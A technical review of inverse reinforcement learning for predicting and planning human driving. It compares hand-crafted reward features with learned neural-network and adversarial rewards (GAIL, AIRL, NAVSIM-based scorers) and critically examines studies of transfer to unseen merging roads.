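Courtesy should matter more to the driver who has to give way, so *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) uses a separate list of features for each role and decision. It draws on 134 ramp merges on Interstate 80, with 80 for training and 54 for testing.

All four lists contain speed, acceleration, jerk, closeness to other cars, and distance from a goal position just ahead of or behind the other car. The list for a freeway driver who decides to pass the merging car also has a feature that compares the gap in front with the gap recommended by the *intelligent driver model* (IDM), a standard formula for following another car. The list for merging in front has that feature and a courtesy term. The lists for yielding and merging behind have neither. A second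 layer of IRL then predicts which decision the driver will make, partly from the lowest cost available for each decision.

These lists are based on plausible guesses about what drivers attend to. For example, Sun and colleagues leave out the IDM feature for yielding drivers because such a driver very likely cares more about the merging car than about the car in front. On 20 test drives, the predicted trajectories differed from the human ones by an average of 0.62 metres over three seconds. But the paper includes no comparison with a single shared list, so the result doesn't show that separate lists help.

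They compared their method's predictions of drivers' decisions with those of a neural network and a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for sequences. Their method had the best overall score, 0.205 against 0.236 and 0.255, where lower is better. But it was the worst of the three at giving a high probability to what the driver did (0.112 against 0.056 and 0.070). It did best on the parts of the score that penalise false alarms about aggressive manoeuvres and failures to anticipate dangerous ones.

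The courtesy term in this study is a hand-written formula, but it uses a cost function that Sun and colleagues had learned from yielding drivers. If that cost function is wrong on a new road, the courtesy term will be wrong too.

### Different weights for different drivers

Another option is to keep one list of features and give each driver separate weights, which Huang and colleagues tried on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Their features are speed, the absolute accelerations and jerk, the time gaps in front and behind, collisions, and the total braking that the ego vehicle forces on others. To calculate that braking, they simulate the surrounding traffic. Each car follows its recorded path until the ego vehicle, or a car already reacting to it, gets too close in front, and then it brakes according to the IDM.

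The researchers set the collision weight to −10 by hand because this predicted drivers' behavior better than learning the weight did. That makes sense because, if no human drive contains a crash, the data place no upper limit on the size of the penalty, as with the single demonstration of merge A.

One highway journey per driver was cut into 50 five-second pieces, with 35 chosen at random for training and the other 15 used for testing. Personal weights predicted the test pieces better than weights shared by all drivers, and performance fell only slightly from training to testing. That small drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pieces must overlap heavily. The journeys lasted 50 to 70 seconds, but the pieces add up to 250 seconds. Most test pieces would therefore share several seconds of driving with a training piece.

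The comparison between personal and shared weights is more useful, though overlap probably makes the personal weights look better than they are. If drivers on one stretch of road differ this much, an average reward learned on one road may fail on another simply because different people drive there.

### Learned weights against an expert's

Once a company has a good list of features, it can have experts set the weights or learn them with IRL. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches at Volkswagen, using recordings from a prototype vehicle and a planner that searches through a large set of candidate drives. The study kept the reward linear and reported that the learned weights performed better than the expert-tuned ones. Silver and colleagues had found the same with their own system in 2012.

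But Rosbach and colleagues recorded only static surroundings and switched off the detection of other road users. Their result therefore applies to features such as lane position and smoothness, not to how much weight to give the gap to a moving car. They also proposed learning a separate reward for each driving environment to extend what a linear reward can cover. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up on finding one set of weights that works on every road.

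### A longer list, built in steps

Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, but Song returned to the approach in August 2026 with a study of cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a small gap and forces the car behind to react. The data come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Whenever a driver has a suitable gap alongside, the model predicts whether that driver will cut in within three seconds or stay in lane. The probabilities follow the same exponential formula as in maximum-entropy IRL, but with only two options, Z is a sum of two terms and can be computed without sampling.

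The base model uses gap size, time to collision, acceleration, relative speed, traffic density and a few yes-or-no features. The enhanced model adds products of features and finer thresholds, such as whether the time to collision is below two seconds. The advanced model adds recent trends and averages over the last half second. A hybrid model combines a similar set of core features with predictions from short simulations of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Song compared all four with an earlier model by Wang and others, which scores each option by the acceleration the IDM predicts and the braking needed to avoid a crash.

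In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and others | 10 | 4.4% | 39.0% | 59.8% |
| Base | 15 | 46.7% | 33.4% | 75.1% |
| Enhanced | 23 | 51.0% | 24.0% | 76.4% |
| Advanced | 33 | 42.0% | 49.0% | 72.1% |
| Hybrid | 36 | 5.3% | 26.0% | 66.4% |

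The best precision and the best recall belong to different models. The enhanced model gained about four points of precision over the base model but lost about nine points of recall, and the advanced model then gained recall and lost precision. Song credits the new features for these changes. The features may be partly responsible, but Song also tuned the weight that training gave to missed cut-ins and the probability threshold for predicting a cut-in. Adjusting either setting trades precision against recall, even with the same features.

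About 21.5% of the events were cut-ins, so a model that always predicted "stay" would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of the five models. Song acknowledges this and reasonably argues that lower accuracy is the trade-off for catching rare events.

The contrast with the benchmark is harder to accept. If 21.5% of events are cut-ins and a model detects 39% of them, its precision can't fall below about 9.7%, even if it raises a false alarm on every event that isn't a cut-in. The reported 4.4% is impossible on data with that mix, and so is the hybrid model's 5.3%. The elevenfold gap in precision is therefore not a like-for-like comparison, though the benchmark may well be worse than the learned models.

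This is also not a test on new roads. Song held out about 30% of the data but does not say how the data were split or whether the held-out part came from different sites. The data were sampled ten times a second, so if the split was by sample, the training and held-out sets could both contain moments from the same cut-in. Song warns that performance may differ on other types of road and in other driving cultures.

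### An incomplete list that people can read

The main objection to hand-crafted features is still that no list is complete. The six features used by Wu and colleagues leave out even the end of the ramp, and only their sampler keeps the car near the middle of the lane. Later lists include some of the missing features, but not all of them. Song points out that two situations can look almost identical in the recordings but end differently because one driver is tired or distracted, and no formula computed from trajectories can capture that.

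People can inspect both the formulas and the weights in a short list of hand-crafted features. For example, they can calculate that exp(−d) is almost zero at a distance d of ten metres, and replace it before the car drives on a freeway. Finding an equivalent fault in a neural network would require a search.

But people can misinterpret features when they inspect them, as Song's study shows. The base model has a feature called "safety", with a learned weight of +2.000 in the score for cutting in. Song takes this to mean that drivers cut in when they feel safe. But the feature is calculated as one divided by the time to collision, so it grows as a crash gets closer, and the positive weight raises the score for cutting in as the situation becomes more dangerous. Song's plots for the advanced model show the same pattern, with higher predicted probabilities at shorter times to collision.

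In a model that predicts other drivers, this may be harmless or even correct, since people who cut in often do so in tight spots. But a planner that maximised the same score would favour near-collisions. The weight, like two others in the same model, is exactly at the limit of 2 that Song imposed on all the weights, so it would probably have been higher without that limit.

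## Learned features: neural-network rewards

The speed feature in Wu and colleagues' list is best exactly at the speed limit, and no weight can move that point. A very small neural network can move it. Suppose the reward for driving at speed v is

R = −w₁·max(0, v − a) − w₂·max(0, a − v),

and training sets a as well as the two weights. If people on some road prefer 11 m/s where the limit is 10, a moves to about 11. If they dislike being slow more than being fast, w₂ ends up larger than w₁.

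The two max terms are inner units of the network that serve as features, although nobody chose in advance where they switch on. A realistic reward network has dozens or thousands of such units in several layers. Its input can be the trajectory, a map drawn as an image, or camera pictures. The last layer often still computes roughly a weighted sum, so the network mainly replaces the hand-crafted feature list.

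The fitting rule is almost the same for a network as for a weighted sum. For each network parameter φ, the gradient is β times the difference between the derivative of the reward with respect to φ at the human's drive and the average of that derivative over the alternatives. In a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to a weight is the feature's value, so the rule reduces to the earlier formula. But with a network, the likelihood can have local maxima that are not global, so two training runs on the same drives can end with different rewards.

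A neural-network reward can express preferences that nobody wrote down, but its inputs limit which ones it can learn. For example, a network that receives only positions and speeds can't learn that drivers respond to turn signals.

One drawback of a more flexible reward is that it needs more data. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2016) shows this in a simple case, where a deep network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring but the reward itself is still a weighted sum. The reward has 208 yes-or-no features, one for each of 16 distance ranges on each of 13 sensors. Because each range has its own weight, the preference for distance can take any shape, much as it could with a neural network. But some distances never occurred in the 90 simulated demonstrations, and their weights came out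 as zero. A neural-network reward would extrapolate to those distances from the ones it was trained on, and can return a large reward or penalty that no data supports.

A neural-network reward is also hard to inspect because its hidden units have no fixed meaning. A unit that responds to small gaps after one training run may respond to something else after the next.

### Guided cost learning

A network reward still needs an estimate of Z. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, get one by training a policy alongside the reward. They tested the method on robot arms, so its performance on new roads is a separate question. The policy could be a second neural network, but they used a simpler controller that sets the motor torques as a linear function of the arm's state, plus some random noise. It starts out random or roughly fitted to the demonstrations. Each round then has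 four steps:

1. Run the current policy a few times and record the trajectories, which researchers call rollouts.
2. Add them to the rollouts from earlier rounds and estimate Z from the whole pool.
3. Adjust the reward network to raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower that of the rollouts, especially the rollouts that the current reward makes most probable.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more reward, while keeping its behaviour varied and limiting how far it can change in one round.

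The fourth step improves the next estimate of Z. Trajectories drawn in proportion to exp(R) are best for estimating Z, and a policy trained for both reward and variety moves towards that distribution. The method also doesn't need to solve a complete planning problem before every reward update, a requirement that made the single-best method slow in Wu and colleagues' timings.

The rollouts over-represent whatever the policy currently prefers, and the second step has to correct for this. In the three-merge example with weights of (−1, −1), exp(R) is about 0.607 for merge A, 0.497 for B and 0.407 for C, so Z is 1.51. Suppose the policy takes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and ten rollouts come out in exactly those proportions. If we divide each exp(R) by the policy's probability of that merge and then average, we get

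(8 × 0.607/0.8 + 0.497/0.1 + 0.407/0.1) / 10 = 1.51.

The division cancels the eight copies of A. Wu and colleagues' re-balancing has a similar purpose, but it relies on a measure of similarity between drives, whereas here the policy's probabilities are known. (Those of the human demonstrations are not, so Finn and colleagues approximate them with a Gaussian.)

### Few demonstrations, many parameters

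In simulated tasks, Finn and colleagues fitted reward networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters using 20 to 32 demonstrations, whereas Wu and colleagues fitted four weights using 80 drives.

With so little data, the training objective can grow without limit. Finn and colleagues say that this happened frequently when they used small batches and left the demonstrations out of the samples for Z. The same omission gave merge A a "probability" of 6.5 when the sum included only B and C. Finn and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

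The network can also overfit, giving high reward to accidental details of the demonstrations. Penalising large weights often isn't enough, because a network's parameters differ greatly in how much they affect the reward. Finn and colleagues added one penalty on rewards that fluctuate rapidly along a trajectory and another on rewards that don't rise steadily over a demonstration. The second penalty makes sense for placing a dish in a rack, and perhaps for a merge, but not for cruising in a lane, where the car isn't approaching any final state.

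The third problem matters most for transfer. Finn and colleagues collected 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each of two tasks on a real robot, placing a dish in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. For a new target position, they compared reusing the learned reward to train a fresh policy with continuing to train the reward and policy together at that position. Both methods succeeded every time with the dish. With the almonds, joint training succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, the reused reward in 34%, and an older sampling method in 10%.

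Finn and colleagues explain that the reward describes good behaviour only near the trajectories it was trained on. For hard tasks, they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. This counts against the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. The method still worked at the new cup position, but it needed trial runs there, which a car could make on every new ramp only in simulation.

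Hand-crafted rewards can also fail. When Finn and colleagues wrote a cost function by hand for the dish task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. When they replaced the network in the pouring task with a simpler cost computed directly from the raw inputs, the robot never succeeded. This comparison shows that the raw inputs needed further processing, but not that a network is better than a well-chosen list of features, because nobody wrote such a list for pouring.

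### Telling human driving from generated driving

Related methods train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to distinguish human driving from a policy's driving. Its output D is the probability that an action in a given situation came from a human. The policy earns more reward when D is higher, so it becomes more human-like, and the discriminator must then be trained to detect subtler differences.

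*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses this reward only to train the policy. One common form is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. An action with D at 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3, and one with D at 0.1 gets about 0.1. But if the policy matches people perfectly, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, and every action gets 0.69. The reward then contains no preferences, because it measures only the remaining difference between the policy and the humans.

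*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) keeps a usable reward by giving the discriminator a fixed form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where f is the output of a network and π is the policy's probability of the action. When D is 0.5, f must equal log π. Suppose that in some situation 70% of drivers brake, 20% hold their speed and 10% accelerate, and the policy has learned to do the same.

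| Action | Human share | GAIL reward | AIRL's f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 0.69 | −0.36 |
| Hold speed | 20% | 0.69 | −1.61 |
| Accelerate | 10% | 0.69 | −2.30 |

AIRL's f still ranks actions after successful training. But that ranking may depend on what happens next on the particular road, so f doesn't necessarily capture a preference that holds on other roads. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a restricted version of the method learns a reward that transfers under certain conditions.

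### GAIL on two highways

GAIL needs no feature list because it rewards behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) presents this as an advantage over methods that can go wrong when their feature list is incomplete.

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied it to NGSIM, using 45 minutes of traffic from each of US Highway 101 and Interstate 80. The networks received 51 numbers, most of them from 20 simulated beams that measured the distance and relative speed of whatever they hit. The rest included speed, lane position and flags for collisions and driving off the road, so people still chose much of the input.

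The researchers simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times each. Behavioural cloning was more accurate for about the first two seconds, but its errors accumulated. The GAIL policies stayed on the road for much longer and had lower collision rates than every other model except a hand-coded controller, whose rate was about the same as that of the better GAIL policy. The better GAIL policy also came closest to the human rate of lane changes. The other cars mostly replayed their recordings and could not react fully, which inflated the collision rates of all the models.

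GAIL did badly on jerk and turn rate. On straight road, the policy kept alternating between small left and right turns. Kuefler and colleagues suggest adding an engineered reward to suppress the oscillation, and a jerk penalty is one of the first terms an engineer would include in a hand-crafted reward. They also say the learned reward "may be quite different from the true reward function" of human drivers. They tested in the same simulated environment they trained in, so the results only show how well the policy imitates drivers on two familiar highways.

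### Adversarial IRL and conditional prediction

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses AIRL to predict how other drivers would respond to an autonomous vehicle's plan. If the planner doesn't account for these responses, the vehicle may wait forever at a busy merge. The system simulates the traffic step by step for each candidate plan, with a copy of the learned policy driving each of the other cars. At one all-way stop, a car turning right and an oncoming car turning left were heading for the same exit. In the simulation, the right-turning car went first, as it had in reality. When the researchers made that car brake for five seconds, the left-turning car went first.

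Konstantinidis and colleagues used the INTERACTION dataset, as Wu and colleagues did, but included all 11 locations, with 36,279 vehicles and 931 minutes of recording. They trained seven models with each method and simulated ten seconds of traffic.

| | Behavioural cloning | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Position error after 10 s | 14.35 m | 13.63 m |
| Vehicles that collided | 10.61% | 0.65% |
| Vehicles that left the track | 5.88% | 0.23% |

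Compared with the cloned policy, AIRL reduced the position error by only about 5% but collisions by a factor of 16. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute this robustness to training in simulation, which exposes the policy to situations that the recordings don't contain. The cloned policy had no such training, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the learned reward.

A constant that the researchers set by hand may also have helped. At first the learned reward was negative on average, so the simulated cars left the track immediately to stop collecting it. This is the same failure as crashing to avoid a penalty for standing still. The researchers fixed this by adding 5 to the reward at every step. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the simulation removes a car once it crashes, so with their discounting, a car that crashes at the start loses about 90 points of this bonus. The bonus in effect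 adds a collision penalty that was not inferred from human driving.

The researchers set aside 30% of the recordings from each location for testing, so every test road also appeared in the training data. They used the learned policy for prediction and did not use the reward any further. They explain that a predictor should reproduce tailgating and reckless driving, while an autonomous vehicle should drive safely and conservatively. They left the design of a planner for such a vehicle to future work.

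### Networks that score candidates

Many recent planners are end-to-end networks that turn sensor data into a set of candidate trajectories, and a second network scores the candidates. The scoring network is a reward function with learned features. But in several of the 2026 systems, most of its training signal comes from a formula. The usual one belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates each candidate for four seconds in recorded traffic:

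score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time to collision and C comfort. A drive with EP at 0.8 and everything else at 1 scores 0.92, and one that leaves the road scores zero. The reward is hand-crafted, including the weights of 5, 5 and 2. Computing it requires the exact positions of other vehicles and road edges, but a network can learn to estimate the reward from camera images.

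Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, trained nine small networks, one for each term of a newer version of this formula. The simulator supplied every label. The researchers used human drives only as starting points, shifting them sideways towards the road edge or forwards towards the car in front. Some of the shifted drives narrowly avoided a violation, and others overlapped the vehicle ahead by 20 centimetres to a metre. Training on the shifted drives raised the benchmark score by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 100 compared with training on the planner's own candidates.

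That is a small gain, but the approach addresses a weakness in Wu and colleagues' method, which discards colliding paths before training. A network needs examples of both colliding and collision-free paths to learn the boundary between them, and human recordings contain few collisions.

*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses human driving more directly. It trains a network of 34 million parameters to check and correct a planner's output. One part learns whether a trajectory needs correction, labelled by whether its NAVSIM score is above 94.8, the human average. The other part learns the direction from the planned trajectory to the human's, and the system moves the plan some way in that direction. This treats the recorded drive as the only right answer. If the plan is to merge behind a car and the human merged ahead of it, moving the plan partway toward the human's trajectory could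 put the vehicle alongside that car.

### DriveReward

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained one with about a billion parameters to judge a trajectory from a front camera image, the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn left". The model writes out its reasoning and then gives scores on seven dimensions. The training labels come from three places:

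- The simulator computes collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort.
- A rule labels command following by checking how far to the side of the human's endpoint the trajectory finishes.
- A larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5, labels legality. It gives 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise.

The human drives supply some of the candidates and the endpoint for the rule, but no preference is inferred from them. DriveReward agrees with Qwen3.5's legality labels 97.6% of the time, which measures how well it copies that model. It is right about collisions 80.6% of the time when checked against the simulator, which is a firmer standard.

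Chen and colleagues then trained a driving policy in Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, using the model as the reward. None of DriveReward's trajectory scores came from Bench2Drive.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| DriveReward's estimate of the NAVSIM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| NAVSIM score computed by rule | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
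| Computed score plus DriveReward's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The estimated score improved the driving score about three quarters as much as the computed score did. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, though the transferred reward is an estimate of a formula. The two extra scores added something that the formula lacked. Comfort fell sharply under every reward, including the computed one. Chen and colleagues note that the comfort score is 1 for nearly all their data, so the reward probably did little to encourage smooth driving.

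DriveReward was much less useful for choosing among finished plans. With four candidates from one planner, a perfect selector would have raised the NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward raised it only to 90.5. Its errors may average out over many training examples, whereas picking the best of four similar trajectories requires fine distinctions.

### Learning from human judgements

Sun, Xie and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *DriveJudge*, selected recordings in which hand-written rules gave a human driver a low score, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators rejected 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second windows they labelled. These cases were chosen to be difficult, so the figure isn't an error rate for ordinary driving, but IRL would have treated all the windows as roughly good demonstrations.

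DriveJudge uses a vision-language model only to decide which of seven hand-written rules apply to the scene. The final score is a weighted average of those rules. If annotators accepted a drive that broke a rule, such as by crossing a lane line to get around an obstacle, the rule is labelled irrelevant to that scene for training. A second training stage uses pairs of trajectories, with the preferred one labelled.

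The researchers measured how often a reasonable drive scores higher than an unreasonable one, where guessing gives 50%. The fixed rules reached 57.7% and DriveJudge 78.9%, but this comparison is biased towards DriveJudge because the test cases come from a collection chosen for low rule scores. The comparison with a supervised classifier, which reached only 58.4%, is more informative. With this amount of data, learning when to apply known rules worked much better than learning to classify the driving directly.

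DriveJudge combines the rules in a weighted average, which could cause problems if a planner used the score as a reward. A collision only removes one term's contribution, and the model can switch that term off, whereas in NAVSIM's formula a collision makes the whole score zero.

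## The test on unseen merging roads

In 2020, Wu and colleagues learned rewards from traffic at roundabouts and applied them unchanged to merging roads with a different layout. Three of the rewards used hand-crafted features, and the fourth was a neural network that learned its own. The network did far worse on the new roads. This is some evidence that hand-crafted features transfer better, but it isn't conclusive because the four systems differed in many other ways.

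The recordings came from two American roundabouts in the INTERACTION dataset. For free driving, the researchers trained on 80 drives across one roundabout and tested on another 33. For merging, they trained on 150 pairs of cars from the other roundabout and tested on another 83. In each pair, one car was entering and one was already circulating, and the researchers used only the part of the recording in which the two cars were interacting.

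The sampling method, the second-order expansion and the single-best method all fitted weighted sums of the same hand-crafted features. The fourth method, guided cost learning, trains a reward network together with a policy. It used the trajectories themselves instead of features, and it trained for 40 minutes on free driving and 30 on merging.

### The results

For each test drive, every method predicted one trajectory. The table gives the MED between predicted and human trajectories, in metres.

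| Method | Free driving, seen | Free driving, unseen | Growth | Merging, seen | Merging, unseen | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.21 | 0.74 | ×3.5 | 0.066 | 0.072 | ×1.1 |
| Single-best | 0.29 | 0.89 | ×3.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | ×1.2 |
| Second-order | 0.23 | 0.90 | ×3.9 | 0.14 | 0.16 | ×1.1 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | ×12.5 | 1.53 | 4.69 | ×3.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that all three methods with hand-crafted features generalise better than guided cost learning. This is true of the four systems they tested. In free driving on the new roads, the guided cost learning network's predictions were about ten car lengths from the human's actual position, while the other methods' predictions stayed within a metre of it.

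But the hand-crafted rewards also lost accuracy. Their errors in free driving grew by a factor of three to four, about as much as the network's error grew in merging. The MED also doesn't distinguish errors along the road from sideways ones, so an average error of 0.74 metres might be harmless if it lies along the road or might put a wheel over a lane line if it is sideways.

We also can't tell how much of this growth is a failure of transfer, because nobody trained a reward on the new roads for comparison. Drives there may be harder to predict with any reward, even one trained on those roads.

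The sampling method's 9% increase in error on the unseen merging roads may not be real. Wu and colleagues report its error on the seen road as 0.066 metres in their comparison of the four methods but 0.072 metres in their test of re-balancing the candidates. Both figures seem to describe the same method on the same drives, and the second equals the error on the unseen roads. The size of the test set is also uncertain. For each test pair, the researchers recorded which method gave the human's drive the highest probability, but the wins add up to 76 instead of 83 (63 for sampling, 9 for second-order, 4 for single-best and none for the network).

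### The likelihoods

The second measure is the probability each reward gives to the human's drive when that drive is compared with the sampler's candidates. The figures below are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Free driving, seen | Free driving, unseen | Merging, seen | Merging, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | −239 | −400 | −516 | −572 |
| Single-best | −399 | −473 | −802 | −871 |
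| Second-order | −662 | −1,154 | −595 | −621 |
| Guided cost learning | −1,378 | −3,140 | −1,197 | −2,899 |

The network is again last in every column. Comparisons between columns are less reliable because the figures appear to be totals over all the test drives, and Wu and colleagues do not say how many drives they tested on the new roads.

It would be more useful to compare the sampling method's reward with one that has learned nothing and scores every drive equally. If −239 is the total for 33 drives, the sampling method gave the typical human drive a log-probability of −7.2, which is a probability of about 1 in 1,400. The equal-scoring reward would do just as well if each human drive competed with about 1,400 candidates, and better if there were fewer. Wu and colleagues don't report the number of candidates, which varies widely in this kind of work. For example, *Pride and Prejudice*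 (2026), a study of how drivers signal their intentions to one another, generates 38,115 three-second trajectories for each scene. The likelihoods therefore show that the sampling method's reward beat the other three, but not how much it had learned.

The same calculation gives the network −41.7 per drive on the seen road. A reward that scored everything equally would need about 10¹⁸ candidates to do as badly. So the network scored some candidates far above what the human did, even on the road where it had trained.

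The likely reason is that guided cost learning trains the reward network against rollouts from its own policy, so the network was never trained to rank the smooth, collision-free drives that the sampler produces. The sampling method was trained on drives of that kind. If this inference is right, the likelihood test gave the sampling method an advantage unrelated to its features.

### Whether the features made the difference

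On the seen roads, the network's error was already 18 times the sampling method's in free driving and 23 times in merging. The network's reward predicted badly even where it was trained, so its failure on other roads is weak evidence about learned features in general.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the fit was poor because the training sets were too small for a deep network to converge well and because real traffic data is noisy. Both explanations are plausible, though Finn and colleagues had trained reward networks on even fewer demonstrations. Finn's group needed extra penalties to prevent overfitting, which Wu and colleagues don't mention using.

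The network also had less information than the hand-crafted rewards. Their speed feature contains the speed limit, and their interaction feature contains the point where the two routes meet, and both were updated for the new road. The network apparently received only trajectories and would have had to infer both, which may partly explain why it did badly on an unfamiliar road.

The rewards differed in form as well as in features. The hand-crafted rewards were weighted sums with at most six weights, and the learned one was a deep network. A network given the same hand-crafted features might also have overfitted such small training sets, in which case the number of parameters would be the cause.

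The most important difference may be how the methods made their predictions. Wu and colleagues say they generated the best trajectory under each learned reward, but they don't say how they did this for the network.

The error of 46.7 metres suggests that the network's predictions did not come from the sampler. Suppose a human drives at a steady speed along a stretch of road, and a candidate must stay on that stretch without reversing. Even a candidate that never moves is, on average, only half the length of the stretch away from the human. An average error of 46.7 metres would therefore require stretches averaging at least 93 metres, even if the candidate stood still in every test drive. It seems much more likely that the predictions came from the policy network, which could drive anywhere. If so, the MED compares a reward combined with a planner that had information about the new road against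 a policy that lacked it. Copied behaviour is supposed to transfer badly, so the figure would be almost no evidence of whether the learned reward transferred.

### How the test kept errors small

Wu and colleagues consider only drives with the same starting and goal conditions as the human's. This is a common way to set up the fitting, but it makes prediction easier than planning.

Suppose a human drives at a steady speed for five seconds, and a candidate trajectory must start and finish at the same places, times and speeds. The candidate brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s², then brakes at 2 m/s² back to its original speed. This would be uncomfortable for a passenger, but the candidate is at most about 3.1 metres from the human, and 1.6 metres away on average. Over two seconds, the same pattern gives an average distance of only 0.25 metres.

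The merging drives contained only the period of interaction, so they were probably shorter than the free ones. That may be why every method had smaller errors in merging, even though merging ought to be harder. A constant-speed prediction might also have scored well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The endpoint can also reveal part of the decision that the reward is supposed to explain. A driver who yields ends up further back than one who goes first, so requiring a candidate to finish where the human did gives it a hint about who went first that isn't available to a planner on a new ramp.

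The formula for the MED is ambiguous. Read literally, it treats the whole list of errors as a single vector and divides that vector's length by the number of time steps, so a constant error of one metre over 50 steps would count as 0.14 metres. This wouldn't affect comparisons between methods on the same drives, but it would distort the growth factors if the drives on the new roads were longer or shorter than those on the old roads.

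Wu and colleagues describe the new roads only as other merging scenarios with different road structures, without naming the sites or saying how many there were. The merging recordings in INTERACTION include a site in China, while both training roundabouts were American. If the test used that site, the drivers changed as well as the road, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect a real difference in preferences.

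All of these tests were open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared each prediction with a recording and no car drove the predicted trajectory. If a prediction leaves too little room, the other car in the recording doesn't brake or swerve in response, and the error doesn't affect where the next prediction starts. The 0.072 metres is therefore evidence of how well the reward predicts a short stretch of human driving, but not of whether a car using it would merge safely.

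### What the weights leave out

The sampling method learned surprising weights for a reward meant to describe merging. Wu and colleagues report the weights without signs, relative to the weight on longitudinal acceleration.

| Feature | Free driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Longitudinal jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Speed | 0.14 | 0.102 |
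| Future distance | not used | 0.007 |
| Future interaction distance | not used | 0.022 |

Each feature is divided by its largest value in the data, so a weight is the penalty for going from zero to that value. Raising both gap features from zero to their maxima adds a penalty of 0.029, the same as raising the acceleration feature from zero to 2.9% of its maximum. Suppose the largest mean squared acceleration in the data was 4 m²/s⁴ (an invented figure). Then 2.9% of it corresponds to steady braking at about 0.34 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. To avoid braking harder than that, a planner that used only this reward would come as close to the other car as anyone in the data did.

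People don't drive this way, so either the fit was poor or something else was keeping the cars apart. The sampler is the obvious candidate, because it had already removed every path that led to a collision. The remaining drives may have differed too little in how close the cars came for it to matter much. Part of the safety in the predictions may therefore come from the sampler rather than the reward. This is an inference from how the method works, and one could test it by putting colliding candidates back into the training set and checking whether the gap weights grow.

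If the inference is right, the sampler would account for some of the transfer to unseen roads that was credited to the reward. The sampler uses the new road's lane centres and obstacles to generate its candidates, so a great deal of hand-written knowledge about staying in lane and avoiding other cars carries over to the new road.

Wu and colleagues infer from the weights that drivers interacting with another car pay more attention to the interaction distance and less to jerk. But the two jerk weights, 0.363 and 0.007, come from datasets with different divisors, and a single bad recording of a merge could have pushed the second towards zero. The low weight does fit another result. In merging on the seen road, the jerk of the predicted trajectories had a relative deviation of 0.54 from the human's, by far the largest of the six features, even though the positions differed by only a few centimetres.

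### Other tests of transfer

No later study appears to have compared hand-crafted and learned features on equal data across several merging roads. Most studies of merging rewards use a single road, as Sun and colleagues did in 2018 with Interstate 80. Jain, Doshi and Banerjee learned the preferences of drivers in the merging lane of a congested freeway in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2019). They asked whether IRL can work without a model of how the traffic responds, and assumed the features were already known.

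*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) uses only the Chinese merging site in INTERACTION. The method infers how deeply each driver reasons about the other while it learns the reward. It reproduced the test interactions better than methods that assume all drivers reason alike. The researchers say this assumption biased the reward weights towards safety and comfort. A wrong model of how drivers respond to each other can therefore distort a reward even on the road where it was learned.

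Claims that IRL generalises well are easier to find than tests of hand-crafted against learned rewards. *HAD-Gen* says a learned reward is supposed to generalise better than imitation, but this is an expectation rather than a finding. *GoIRL* reports better generalisation than existing supervised predictors, but it compares IRL using learned map features with supervised learning.

The closest thing to a large transfer test is between countries rather than merging roads. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model on German highways and moved it to China and the United States. One part of the model is meant to capture what all drivers share, and a set of weights the local culture. The researchers either used the German model unchanged or refitted the weights with a little local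 data, then checked how closely the model's times to collision matched those of real drivers.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Weights refitted on 1.33% (China) or 2.2% (US) of local data | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
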